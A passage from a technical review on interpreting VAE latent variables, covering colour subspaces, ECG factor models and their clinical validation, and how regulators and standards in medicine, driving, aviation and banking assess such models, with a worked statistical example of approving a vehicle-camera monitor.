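Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, use retraining to build an averaged interpretation. Their model, bfVAE, combines the penalties of the β-VAE and FactorVAE. It also sets a target for the divergence from the prior, so that training no longer pushes the divergence towards zero. The interpretation takes five steps:

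1. Train the model ten times from different seeds (five times for celebrity faces).
2. In each run, traverse every latent variable for every input, and compute the variance of each output feature along the traversal. Averaging over inputs gives a table with a row for each latent variable and a column for each feature.
3. Use the divergence from the prior to separate informative latent variables from collapsed ones. The run with the most informative variables becomes the reference.
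4. Correlate the rows of every other run with those of the reference. Match the pair with the highest correlation, set both aside, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.
5. Reorder the rows accordingly and average the tables.

Changing a latent variable's sign does not affect the variance, and the matching undoes any reordering. But if a run has mixed two variables by rotation, each of their rows shows the features of both, and neither using variances nor reordering the rows can separate them. The averaged table shows the size of each effect but does not test its significance. It can also hide disagreement between runs, so a careful user would check how many runs had a good match for each variable.

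The traversals check the decoder. Lang and colleagues also check the encoder, by predicting its means from the input features with a regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

On data about white wines, one latent variable affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. Both groups make chemical sense. On statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, the researchers interpreted a variable linked to fouls, red cards, free kicks and possession as "game control". That model had only 102 training examples, and it is easy to think of a plausible name for a variable after seeing its list of features.

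They also condense each table into an index from 0 to 1, which is high when latent variables affect separate sets of features. For bfVAE, the traversal tables gave 0.89 and 0.91 on two synthetic datasets, but 0.08 on gene expression, 0.12 on faces, 0.13 on football and 0.18 on digits. A low value is not necessarily a fault, since one gene can take part in several processes. The index also depends on the method, as the regression tables gave 0.46 for the same football data.

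Lang and colleagues report that the index agrees with scores based on true factors, but the agreement is loose. On the smaller synthetic dataset, FactorVAE scored far higher than the β-VAE on the index, at 0.81 against 0.37, but the two were almost equal on a score by Kim and Mnih, at 0.90 and 0.89. Lang and colleagues call the index a non-causal proxy.

### Colour as a subspace

Most of these checks examine one latent variable at a time, but a VAE can encode a property in an orderly way without giving it a variable of its own. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, found an example in the VAE of FLUX.1, a text-to-image generator. They encoded 400 solid-colour images, averaged each image's code over its patches, and ran a principal component analysis. Three components accounted for 100% of the variance. The first ran from dark to light. In the plane of the other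 two, direction corresponded to hue and distance from the centre to saturation.

Solid colours vary in only three ways, but a nonlinear encoder could have spread that variation across many more dimensions, so the flatness of the colour subspace is informative. Pach and colleagues then tested the interpretation by prediction and by intervention. They used the codes of eight reference colours to derive formulas that convert a position in the subspace into hue, saturation and lightness. After correcting for the stage of generation, they could use the formulas to predict the colours of unfinished images without running the decoder. Moving the codes within the subspace shifted objects towards a chosen colour. The VAEs of three other generators organised colour in a similar way.

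Solid-colour images can't show how colour interacts with shape, so Santamaria and colleagues used natural images. They found a colour subspace, spread across several channels, in the VAEs of five generators. Small shifts in a channel changed only the colour, but larger shifts also altered edges and textures, so the subspace is only partly separate from the rest of the latent code.

A system that uses the recovered axes makes generators follow numerical colour codes. On one set of standard web colours, it raised FLUX's accuracy from 5.9% to 81.2%. The axes are not solely responsible for this gain, because the system also replaces the code in the prompt with the nearest colour name and uses a trained network to choose the size of each shift.

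The two groups describe colour differently, one by hue and saturation and the other by opposed pairs such as red and green. The descriptions are compatible because hue and saturation are the angle and radius in the plane that the opposed pairs span. Duan and colleagues had already argued that several coordinate systems for colour are equally valid and that disentanglement scores wrongly penalise all but one. These VAEs would score poorly on colour under a measure based on one variable per factor, even though the information is easy to read along the right axes.

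However, both groups found those axes because they could measure the colour of any image and search the code for directions that tracked it. A scientist looking for a property that nobody has identified yet has no such measurement.

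## Reports from medicine, driving and science

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are harder to interpret than colour because nobody has a complete list of the factors that shape them, although cardiologists can measure some of their properties, such as heart rate. Several teams have trained VAEs on about a million or more ECGs and tried to work out what the latent variables mean.

### The ECG reduced to 21 factors

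A normal heartbeat appears on an ECG as a P wave when the upper chambers activate, a QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a T wave when the ventricles recover. In 2022, cardiologists at the University Medical Center Utrecht published FactorECG, a β-VAE trained on 1,144,331 ECGs from 251,473 patients. They condensed each recording into a median beat and gave the VAE no diagnoses.

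Twenty-one of the 32 latent variables affected the reconstructed ECGs. The reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.90 with the originals, but only 0.62 to 0.70 for two rarer patterns, ventricular tachycardia and the raised ST segment of a suspected heart attack. The latent variables therefore describe common ECGs better than those from some emergencies.

To interpret the factors, the team ran latent traversals from −5 to 5 and compared the factors with standard measurements. Factor 10 is clearly heart rate. It had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured rate, and raising it brought the previous beat's T wave into view, as a faster heartbeat would. Other labels have weaker support. The factor most closely related to QRS duration had a correlation of only −0.47 with it, accounting for 22% of the variance, and the recovery of the ventricles was spread over five factors.

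The team interpreted the traversals themselves. A panel of five heart specialists labelled the test ECGs with diagnoses, but the team did not report asking outside clinicians to name or use the factors.

They then compared simple models that used the factors with a black-box network that used the median beat directly. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

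| Task | Model using the factors | AUROC, factors | AUROC, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ECG diagnoses | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ejection fraction below 35% | Boosted decision trees | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within one year | Boosted decision trees | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The hospital's existing rule-based program scored 0.73 on the diagnoses. Predictions from the factors were noticeably worse than the black box's on two diagnoses that depend on the height of the QRS complex, probably because the VAE did not always reconstruct that height correctly. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees and are hard to interpret, so the team used a separate method, SHAP, to estimate how much each factor contributed to a prediction.

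The factors also revealed a possible bias. A raised ST segment was an important predictor of low ejection fraction, which suggests that the model was partly detecting acute heart attacks. These are much more common among patients in a large hospital than in a screening programme, so the model might perform worse in screening.

Two critics wrote to the journal that the team had shown correlations with familiar measurements but no evidence of better explanations. They suggested training the boosted trees on those measurements instead. In *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods*, van de Leur, Hassink and van es (2022) replied that the measurements alone do not predict as well as the factors. They also argued that heatmaps, the usual way to explain ECG networks, show only where on the trace the network responded. A highlighted T wave could mean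 that its height, shape or timing mattered, whereas a traversal shows the change in shape.

This is an advantage over heatmaps, but it does not show that clinicians understand the predictions better. The reply also calls the method reproducible because a pretrained VAE always gives the same factors for the same ECG. That is true of any fixed encoder whose mean is used as the code, and it does not show whether retraining the VAE would produce the same factors.

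### Validation in Virginia with a retrained VAE

Cardiac resynchronisation therapy uses a pacemaker to make the two ventricles contract together, but many patients do not benefit. *Electrocardiogram-based deep learning improves outcome prediction following cardiac resynchronization therapy* applied FactorECG to 1,306 patients from three academic centres. FactorECG predicted death, an implanted heart pump or a transplant with a C-statistic (read like an AUROC) of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the guideline ECG criteria.

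Van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues (2026) were the first to validate the existing model outside the Netherlands, using 161 patients at the University of Virginia (*External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm*). They counted a patient as a responder if the volume of the left ventricle at the end of a contraction had shrunk by at least 15% after six months.

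The C-statistic was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.76. The American Heart Association's criteria for left bundle branch block, a delay in activating the left ventricle, had a C-statistic of 0.51. They were a weak baseline because 87% of the Virginia patients met them, which left little ability to separate responders from the rest. The paper describes 0.67 as similar to the 0.69 of the development study, but that study's abstract gives 0.69 for the clinical endpoint, not for ventricular volume.

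The predicted risks were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.64 instead of the ideal 1. If we ignore a small overall offset, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 71%, and a predicted 20% to about 29%. A doctor could still use the model to rank patients, but its percentages need recalibration before they can be taken literally.

The team also trained a new VAE, because the original accepted only median beats computed by one manufacturer's software. They used the same procedure and reported the same performance, but the factors differed. In the original VAE, left bundle branch block appeared as a low value of factor 26. In the new one, factor 9 runs from left to right bundle branch block. The change of number is harmless, but anyone who had learned to read the old factors would have to check every label again.

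Factor 9 was also the most important predictor of response in Virginia, which fits the established view that the therapy works by correcting a delay on the left side. Refitting the model to the Virginia patients raised the C-statistic to 0.74, and adding two measurements from heart scans raised it to 0.79. The researchers call these later analyses exploratory because there were only 71 non-responders.

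In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes and cardiovascular diseases*, other researchers trained the Utrecht VAE further on the ECGs of 41,927 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Such fine-tuning can also change what a factor represents.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) dispute the Utrecht team's claim that its readable pipeline predicted as well as a black box. They trained β-VAEs on about 1.2 million ECGs from a Boston hospital and added 2.2 million from primary care in Brazil for their best model. They predicted age, sex and death within five years with a series of models, each easier to read than the last. For age, the table gives the average error in years,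 so lower is better.

| Model | Input | Age error | Sex, AUROC | Death, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Full recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network | VAE reconstruction | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | VAE factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | VAE factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | VAE factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

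SCAN is a second VAE that links labels to the factors in both directions, so it can also generate the typical ECG for a given age. The researchers compared these ECGs with published knowledge and found, for example, that intervals lengthened and QRS complexes shrank with age, as cardiologists would expect.

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Utrecht's black box was given only the median beat, so the comparison left out whatever the full recording would have added. For ejection fraction and mortality, the Utrecht pipeline used boosted trees, which can combine factors in complicated ways. The closest match to this setup in the table above is the comparison between the deep network on median beats and the small neural network, where the AUROC for death falls by only 0.03. The loss is larger with the linear model, the kind a person can read. Utrecht's logistic regression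 came within 0.02 of the black box on ECG diagnoses, so the loss in performance depends on the task.

The VAE also discards detail that the deep network can use. Some of it may be clinically useful, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that some may be pacemaker spikes or muscle activity that just happen to correlate with the outcome. Discarding those signals could improve a model even if its test score falls.

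In their results, the number of latent variables in use also depended on the target they set for the divergence from the prior, so 21 is not the natural number of factors in an ECG. A target of 25 nats gave 18 factors, 100 nats gave 29, and 200 nats gave 51. With the Brazilian data and a target of 250 nats, the count reached 80. By eye, the main factors seemed to represent similar ECG features across these models, but the researchers did not measure the agreement.

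### Genetic evidence for ECG factors

Researchers can use genetics to test whether factors are related to biology without having to name them. In *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants of the electrocardiogram*, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) trained a separate VAE on 1,048,778 ECGs from the same Boston hospital. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 10 and chose 0.25, partly by looking at the traversals. The VAE used 20 of its 30 latent variables.

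The autoencoder reconstructed heartbeats from outside data well. The average correlation between original and reconstructed beats was 0.94 on new Boston ECGs and 0.95 on 42,248 ECGs from UK Biobank, whose participants are generally healthier than hospital patients.

The researchers then searched the genomes of 31,118 UK Biobank participants for variants associated with each of the VAE's factors. They found 65 regions, 27 of which did not appear in the same search using 11 conventional ECG measurements. That search found 51 regions, including 13 not found with the factors.

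To look for new associations, the researchers relaxed the significance threshold and took 46 regions that earlier research had not linked to the ECG. In 18,987 further participants, six of these had a p-value below 0.05 and an effect in the same direction. About one of the 46 would meet both criteria by chance, so most of the six are probably real.

These results are stronger evidence for the code as a whole than for its individual axes. If the latent variables were rotated, each would still be associated with genes, because it would be a mixture of heritable traits. Many regions were associated with several uncorrelated factors. Only comparing retrained models could show whether these 20 axes are stable.

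### Traffic scenes from a pedestrian's viewpoint

In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) examine a driver assistance system that predicts what a nearby pedestrian will see next. A VAE compresses each view into 50 latent variables, and a separate prediction network forecasts their values for the next view. All the data come from the CARLA simulator, with each pixel labelled by type, such as road, car or pedestrian.

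Changing one or a few latent variables had almost no visible effect on the VAE's output. The researchers therefore divided the 50 variables into five blocks of ten and raised all the values in a block by 1, 2 or 3. In their main example, raising one block added a car and raising another added a pedestrian. They ran the procedure on 30 scenes and judged the pictures themselves.

This is weak evidence that the blocks have meanings. The order of a VAE's latent variables is arbitrary, so neighbouring variables have no special relationship. The researchers also tried several ways of dividing the variables and kept the one that was easiest to interpret.

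They also built what they call a transparent backbone for a VAE. It describes each scene as a weighted sum of fixed pictures obtained by singular value decomposition, a linear method closely related to principal component analysis. A person can look at each picture to see what its weight means. They describe the backbone's performance in the abstract as comparable to that of trained VAEs, but its reconstruction error was 0.179 at best and 0.521 with stronger smoothing, compared with 0.024 for the VAE. The backbone is not yet a VAE because it has no encoder distribution, and they leave combining the two to future work.

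The remaining results concern the prediction network. Roshdi and colleagues could interpret 82 of its 512 memory cells. One was active while the pedestrian stopped and looked around before crossing. Heatmaps of what influenced the predictions correlated at 0.46 with maps of human attention, but the attention maps came from a model of drivers, not pedestrians. When the researchers raised the block of latent variables that added a car, the network predicted a cyclist instead. This is a useful warning about the predictor, but it doesn't make the VAE's latent variables easier to interpret.

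### Galaxies with some causes known

Ganguli and colleagues developed Aux-VAE, a model that ties some latent variables to measured factors and leaves the rest free. They tested it mainly on simulated telescope images of galaxies. Five known quantities determined each image: brightness, radius, two components of the distortion caused by gravity, and the telescope's blur.

The match score for each supplied quantity is its largest correlation with a latent variable, divided by the sum of its correlations with all of them. A score of 1 means that the quantity correlates with only one latent variable. With all five quantities supplied, Aux-VAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.65 for IDVAE, an earlier model that also uses measurements, and 0.48 for a β-VAE, which uses none. The comparison favours Aux-VAE because its training objective rewards much the same correlations that the score measures.

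The more realistic tests withheld some quantities. Given only the radius and the distortion, Aux-VAE scored 0.94 on them but spread brightness across several free variables. A scientist who had not thought of brightness would therefore see signs of a missing cause but could not identify it from any one variable.

Adding noise to the free variables showed how much the model relied on them. The noise did no visible harm to the reconstructions when the model was given all five quantities, but damaged them badly when it was given only brightness and blur. Astronomers could use this check to see whether the known quantities are enough to describe a set of images. The evidence on galaxies so far comes only from simulations, though, and Ganguli and colleagues leave real data to future work. *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs* (van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues,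 2025) divides the latent variables of an ECG model in a similar way, with one set for the diagnostic label and another for everything else.

### Explanations, reasons and tests of robustness

When a logistic regression uses VAE factors, each factor's contribution to a prediction is exactly its value times its coefficient. It is less clear how the encoder gets that value from the ECG. A traversal shows how the decoder's output changes with the factor, but not which features of the ECG led the encoder to that value.

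The connection is even looser when researchers use a VAE to explain a different network. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, a neural network predicted the progression of leaking heart valves. The researchers fitted a linear regression from a VAE's latent variables to those predictions and displayed traversals of the three most important variables. The traversals show which ECG shapes accompany a high predicted risk, but the network may have relied on something else that tends to occur with those shapes.

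Accurate predictions do not guarantee good explanations. *Multimodal explainable artificial intelligence identifies patients with non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy at risk of lethal ventricular arrhythmias* used VAEs to encode ECGs and heart scans. In an external group of patients, the combined model reached an AUROC of 0.84, with a wide confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.96, and overestimated the risk. The reconstructed scans had a structural similarity of only 0.39 to the originals, so a latent traversal may omit details that matter in a patient's scan.

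Robustness has received little attention in this work. Of the six studies described in detail here (the original FactorECG study, its validation in Virginia, the two Boston studies on accuracy and genetics, and the studies of traffic scenes and galaxies), none attacked the VAE's input or added random noise to it. Two tested the VAE on a new population, one in Virginia and the other in UK Biobank. Only one, by Patlatzoglou and colleagues, measured how predictions respond to a deliberate change in the input.

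One study compared predictions from original median beats with predictions from the VAE's smoother reconstructions of them. A deep network trained on the originals performed 9% worse on the reconstructions, and its two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.85. A network trained on reconstructions performed about equally well on both, with a correlation of 0.98. Training on a VAE's output can therefore make a classifier less dependent on fine detail. However, the test did not search for harmful changes, and an attacker could target the encoder.

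## How the properties are assessed in regulated and safety-critical uses

A company that builds a VAE into a medical device, a car or a bank's software has to convince a regulator, a certification body or an internal reviewer that the product is fit for use. These assessors judge the whole product, in which the VAE may be a small component, and their requirements depend on what the product does and what harm it could cause. A probabilistic design does not substitute for test results under any of the laws, guidance or standards discussed below.

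### European law on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as judging a person's creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

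In December 2026, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are law but do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their makers change the design significantly. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where medical device law and similar laws already give equal protection, and it can relax the AI Act's requirements there.

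The European Commission's text of *Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not require the variables inside the model to be named. A hospital could receive a full list of labelled latent variables and still lack what the article requires if the list does not help a doctor interpret a risk score.

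The European Commission's *Article 15* treats robustness and cybersecurity separately. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and a backup or fail-safe plan can contribute to it. Cybersecurity means resilience to people who try to manipulate the system, and the article explicitly includes adversarial examples. A certificate against adversarial perturbations is therefore evidence of cybersecurity in the AI Act's sense, but it does not show how well an ECG model works with a new brand of recorder, which the Act would treat as robustness.

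The article requires an "appropriate" level of each property but gives no figures. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. VAE developers therefore have no official European measure of robustness to aim for yet.

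Neither article names a type of model, but the Omnibus adds a list of codes that describe which systems a certification body is competent to assess. The list sorts most machine learning by the data it processes, such as signals or images. It has a separate code for generative AI but none for probabilistic models. A VAE that only encodes ECGs would seem to belong under signals, but a product that also shows doctors decoded heartbeats might need the generative code as well.

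### Cars and aircraft

Articles 13 and 15 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation are in Section B of Annex I. For Section B products, the Omnibus leaves in place little more than the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing, and the articles that amend the sector laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected most AI-driven autonomous and assistance systems in vehicles to be high-risk, but the detailed obligations have to come through vehicle law. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

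The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. This covers a VAE that warns when a car's camera has lost its view of the road, but not one that only adjusts the cabin lighting.

Car makers use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It supplements the older standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a working camera dazzled by the sun. A manufacturer starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle and derives requirements for the AI component from them. It then has to show that its data cover the intended operating conditions. It also has to test the component and plan how to monitor it after release. An assurance argument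 links this evidence to the safety claim. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove that a property such as a stable output holds for every input in a stated range. The interval method behind certified VAE training is a formal method of this kind. For a VAE, the maker would also have to state the probability with which the property holds. The series describes how to assess robustness but does not set a pass mark, so the maker still has to justify the range of inputs.

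In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the idea of learning assurance, in which a developer documents how it chose the data, trained the model and verified the result. An assessor can then judge whether the model will perform as required on new inputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) recounts the agency's early steps. In its 2020 roadmap, EASA expected the first approvals of systems that assist people by 2025 and autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its first guidance, in 2021, covered only systems that assist a human, and a second issue in 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human. The guidance is not binding, and in November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI.

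In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Valentin explains why disentangled latent variables might be useful in aviation. In conventional certification, engineers trace how a program gets from input to output through meaningful intermediate values. A neural network has millions of intermediate values with no such meaning. If a few latent variables recovered known physical quantities, engineers could again check the calculation at an intermediate step.

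His example is a camera that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The quantities of interest are the sideways offset from the centre line and the angle to it. The time of day and the choice of runway also change the picture but should not change the estimate. He proposes tests that an assessor could run as code:

- Only one latent variable should be able to predict the offset, and only one the angle.
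- Neither of these variables should predict the time of day or the runway.
- The model should still work on combinations of conditions withheld from training.
- The predicted uncertainty should match the actual errors, both overall and within each condition.

One uncertainty test measures where each true value falls in the predicted distribution. If the predictions are right, the share of the distribution below the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. If the errors are Gaussian but three times as large as the model predicts, the true values fall mostly in the tails and the variance rises to about 0.18.

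Testing within each condition matters because mistakes in different conditions can cancel out. Suppose a model always predicts an error variance of 1, while the actual variance is 0.25 by day and 1.75 at night. With equal numbers of day and night images, the actual variance averages 1, so the model passes the overall test even though it is overconfident at night.

The tests on latent variables need the true offset and angle, which can be surveyed at an airfield, but there is no equivalent way to measure the causes of an ECG. These tests are also Valentin's proposals, and passing them would not by itself satisfy EASA.

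Tran, Dolph and Zhao, in *Enhancing Neural Network Explainability with Variational Autoencoders*, tried something similar at NASA's Langley Research Center, with small uncrewed aircraft in mind. They trained a β-VAE with 32 latent variables on celebrity faces. Fourteen of the variables visibly changed the face, and several had a fairly clear meaning, such as hair length or head direction. The two that controlled smiling also changed features such as skin tone, facial hair or face width. Tran and colleagues concluded that the approach is "not yet applicable to a critical system".

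The researchers also used a β-TCVAE to detect images that were not faces. Some of these images had a low mean squared error because they were mostly plain areas that the decoder could match. Replacing this error with structural similarity helped. Detection became highly accurate once the researchers trained a classifier on the latent variables and reconstruction errors, using 1,000 non-face images. That result is weaker evidence that the method would detect unanticipated hazards, because the classifier had already seen examples of non-face images. Fog may cause similarly low errors in images from vehicle cameras, because it also removes detail.

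### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) main guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, which the agency marks as non-binding and not for implementation. It covers what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device and how they should manage risks over its lifetime. An earlier FDA priority list put the final version in its second tier. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

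The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is relevant to VAEs because the agency considers it most relevant to deep learning and neural networks, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency wants a device's labelling to explain the model's inputs, outputs and development, and to describe the validation data, performance metrics, tools for monitoring performance and known limitations. A VAE's encoder variance could appear among the outputs, but the manufacturer would have to explain what it means and how well it performs.

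MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that AI algorithms must be trained on data that reflect the intended users. The Utrecht ECG model's data came from a large hospital, so an assessor would want separate evidence for its use in screening.

The FDA has final guidance on planned changes. A manufacturer can describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the original device. RAPS (2024), the news service of a regulatory affairs society, reported that the FDA finalised this guidance on 3 December 2024. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025, after further public input.

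Such a plan would be hard to write for a VAE with labelled latent variables. When the Utrecht team retrained its ECG model, left bundle branch block moved to a different factor, although overall performance stayed the same. If the plan required only an accuracy check, the update would pass and doctors would read the wrong factor. The plan would also need a test that matches old variables to new ones and a rule for variables that have no match.

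Generative AI in medical devices may get separate rules. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject on 18 August, a step before draft guidance. A VAE is a generative model in the statistical sense, so a manufacturer whose device displays images or heartbeats decoded by a VAE should ask the agency which advice applies.

### Model risk in banks

Bank supervisors have dealt with unreliable models for longer than most regulators. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, two years before Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE. Its definition of a model covered almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out comparable principles in a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024.

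Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers should examine whether the design and assumptions of a model are sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They should be independent of the developers and have enough authority to force changes.

For example, a reviewer of the design of Rossi's β-VAE for bank accounts would ask why the bank chose a particular β, how many latent variables have collapsed, and whether another random seed gives the same variables. Monitoring would involve checking whether customers' behaviour has drifted away from the training data. Comparing outputs with outcomes would be the hardest part, because confirmed cases of financial crime are rare and often come to light years later. When outcomes are this scarce, the soundness of the design and the stability of the latent variables matter more.

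### A worked assessment of a vehicle-camera monitor

Suppose a car maker wants approval for a lane-keeping system. A neural network estimates the car's position in its lane from a front camera. A VAE monitors the same images and, if they become unreliable, alerts the driver and hands back control. The car, its test results and the acceptance figures are invented, but the statistics apply to any monitor of this kind.

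The maker first has to state a claim that a test could refute. For example, it could claim that the monitor raises an alarm within one second when heavy rain, fog, dirt on the lens or low sun makes the lane estimate wrong by more than 30 centimetres. The claim would also specify a miss rate below 1% for each hazard and no more than one false alarm in ten hours. This is better than claiming that "the VAE recognises unfamiliar images", which is too vague and describes the wrong property. An unusual lorry may be unfamiliar without affecting the lane estimate, and worn lane markings may mislead the network even if they look ordinary.

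The claim holds only under stated operating conditions, which here are motorway driving in daylight at up to 130 km/h, with one camera model in a fixed position. The car must detect when it leaves these conditions, for example from a map and a clock. The test drives must also include combinations such as rain with low sun, because testing each separately could miss a failure that occurs only when both are present.

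A camera running at 10 frames a second takes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Most drivers would soon ignore it. One false alarm in ten hours is a rate of one in 360,000 frames, and a conformal threshold that strict would need at least about that many calibration frames.

The maker might instead require two suspicious frames in a row, but this adds little protection against false alarms, because a road sign that confuses the VAE for a second produces ten suspicious frames in a row. Requiring two frames would cut the rate to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million (roughly one false alarm in 28 hours), only if frames were independent. The assessor should therefore accept only a rate measured in alarms per hour of real driving.

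If the true rate were one alarm in ten hours, and alarms occurred independently, the chance of driving 30 hours without any would be about 5%. Thirty hours without an alarm are therefore just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. The maker needs about 47 hours if there is one alarm, and about 63 if there are two. If it records 70 hours on different roads and days and gets two false alarms, the upper limit on the rate is 0.09 alarms an hour, and the monitor passes.

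The miss rate has to be measured over independent trials, each a separate episode in which the lane estimate was wrong, since 300 frames from one downpour are closer to one trial than to 300. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A result of no misses in 300 trials therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Splitting the 300 episodes evenly among the four hazards would not be enough to show a 1% limit for each one, because 75 trials with no misses show only that the miss rate for that hazard is below about 4%.

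The maker's results are as follows.

| Hazard | Episodes | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 300 | 0 | Just under 1% | Accept |
| Dirt on the lens | 480 | 1 | Just under 1% | Accept |
| Low sun | 300 | 0 | Just under 1% | Accept |
| Fog | 300 | 4 | About 3% | Reject |

The monitor fails on fog because the VAE reconstructs a grey, featureless image well, so the error stays low, as Tran and colleagues' plain pictures suggest. The maker adds a simple check of image contrast. It cannot reuse the 300 fog episodes to test the change, because it chose the new threshold after seeing them, so it collects another 300 and gets no misses. The contrast check could also cause false alarms, so the maker has to repeat the false-alarm test on the new version, which passes.

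The assessor also measures how long the alarm takes. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres in the one second allowed. A monitor that samples many latent codes per frame must finish within the 100 milliseconds before the next frame arrives, or the delay will grow.

Deliberate attacks need a different test because someone could paint lines on the road that mislead the lane network while keeping the VAE's reconstruction error low. The assessor should ask for a test that attacks both networks at once and is designed with knowledge of the monitor, since testing with weaker attacks overstates robustness.

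A robustness certificate would be of limited help for a vehicle camera. The largest change certified for colour images is about 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but a raindrop on the lens can change a pixel by ten times as much. The certified VAEs also process far smaller images than such a camera produces.

Doubts remain after the monitor passes. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year and meet a listed hazard once every 100 hours, there would be 300,000 encounters a year, and a miss rate of 1% would mean 3,000 misses. Most would probably not cause a crash, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road, but the assessment has not tested how well drivers do this. Real storms may also differ from the test rain if the maker staged it with sprinklers or generated it in a simulator.

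The most serious doubt concerns hazards that nobody listed. The tests cover rain, fog, dirt and sun, so the monitor's miss rate for smoke or a cracked lens is unknown. Reports from cars in use can reveal such gaps, but only after a car has encountered the hazard. The results also apply to only one set of trained weights, so the maker has to test the monitor again if it retrains the VAE, even on the same data.

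### Matching claims to evidence

The same approach works for the other properties claimed for VAEs. The table lists evidence an assessor could reasonably accept and the gap that most often remains.

| Claimed property | Evidence an assessor could accept | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent variable has a meaning | Agreement with measured quantities on new data, and the same variables after retraining from several seeds | Latent traversals from a single model, with no stability test |
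| The latent variables explain a decision | Predictions that change as the explanation implies when the input changes, and a study with the intended users | Traversals that illustrate the decoder while another network makes the decision |
| Resistance to deliberate perturbations | A certificate for a perturbation size based on a realistic threat, or a strong adaptive attack on the complete system | A certificate for a size that does not match real hazards, or an attack on the encoder alone |
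| Tolerance of ordinary changes | Tests at new sites, in other weather and with other equipment | Tests with random noise or data from one site |
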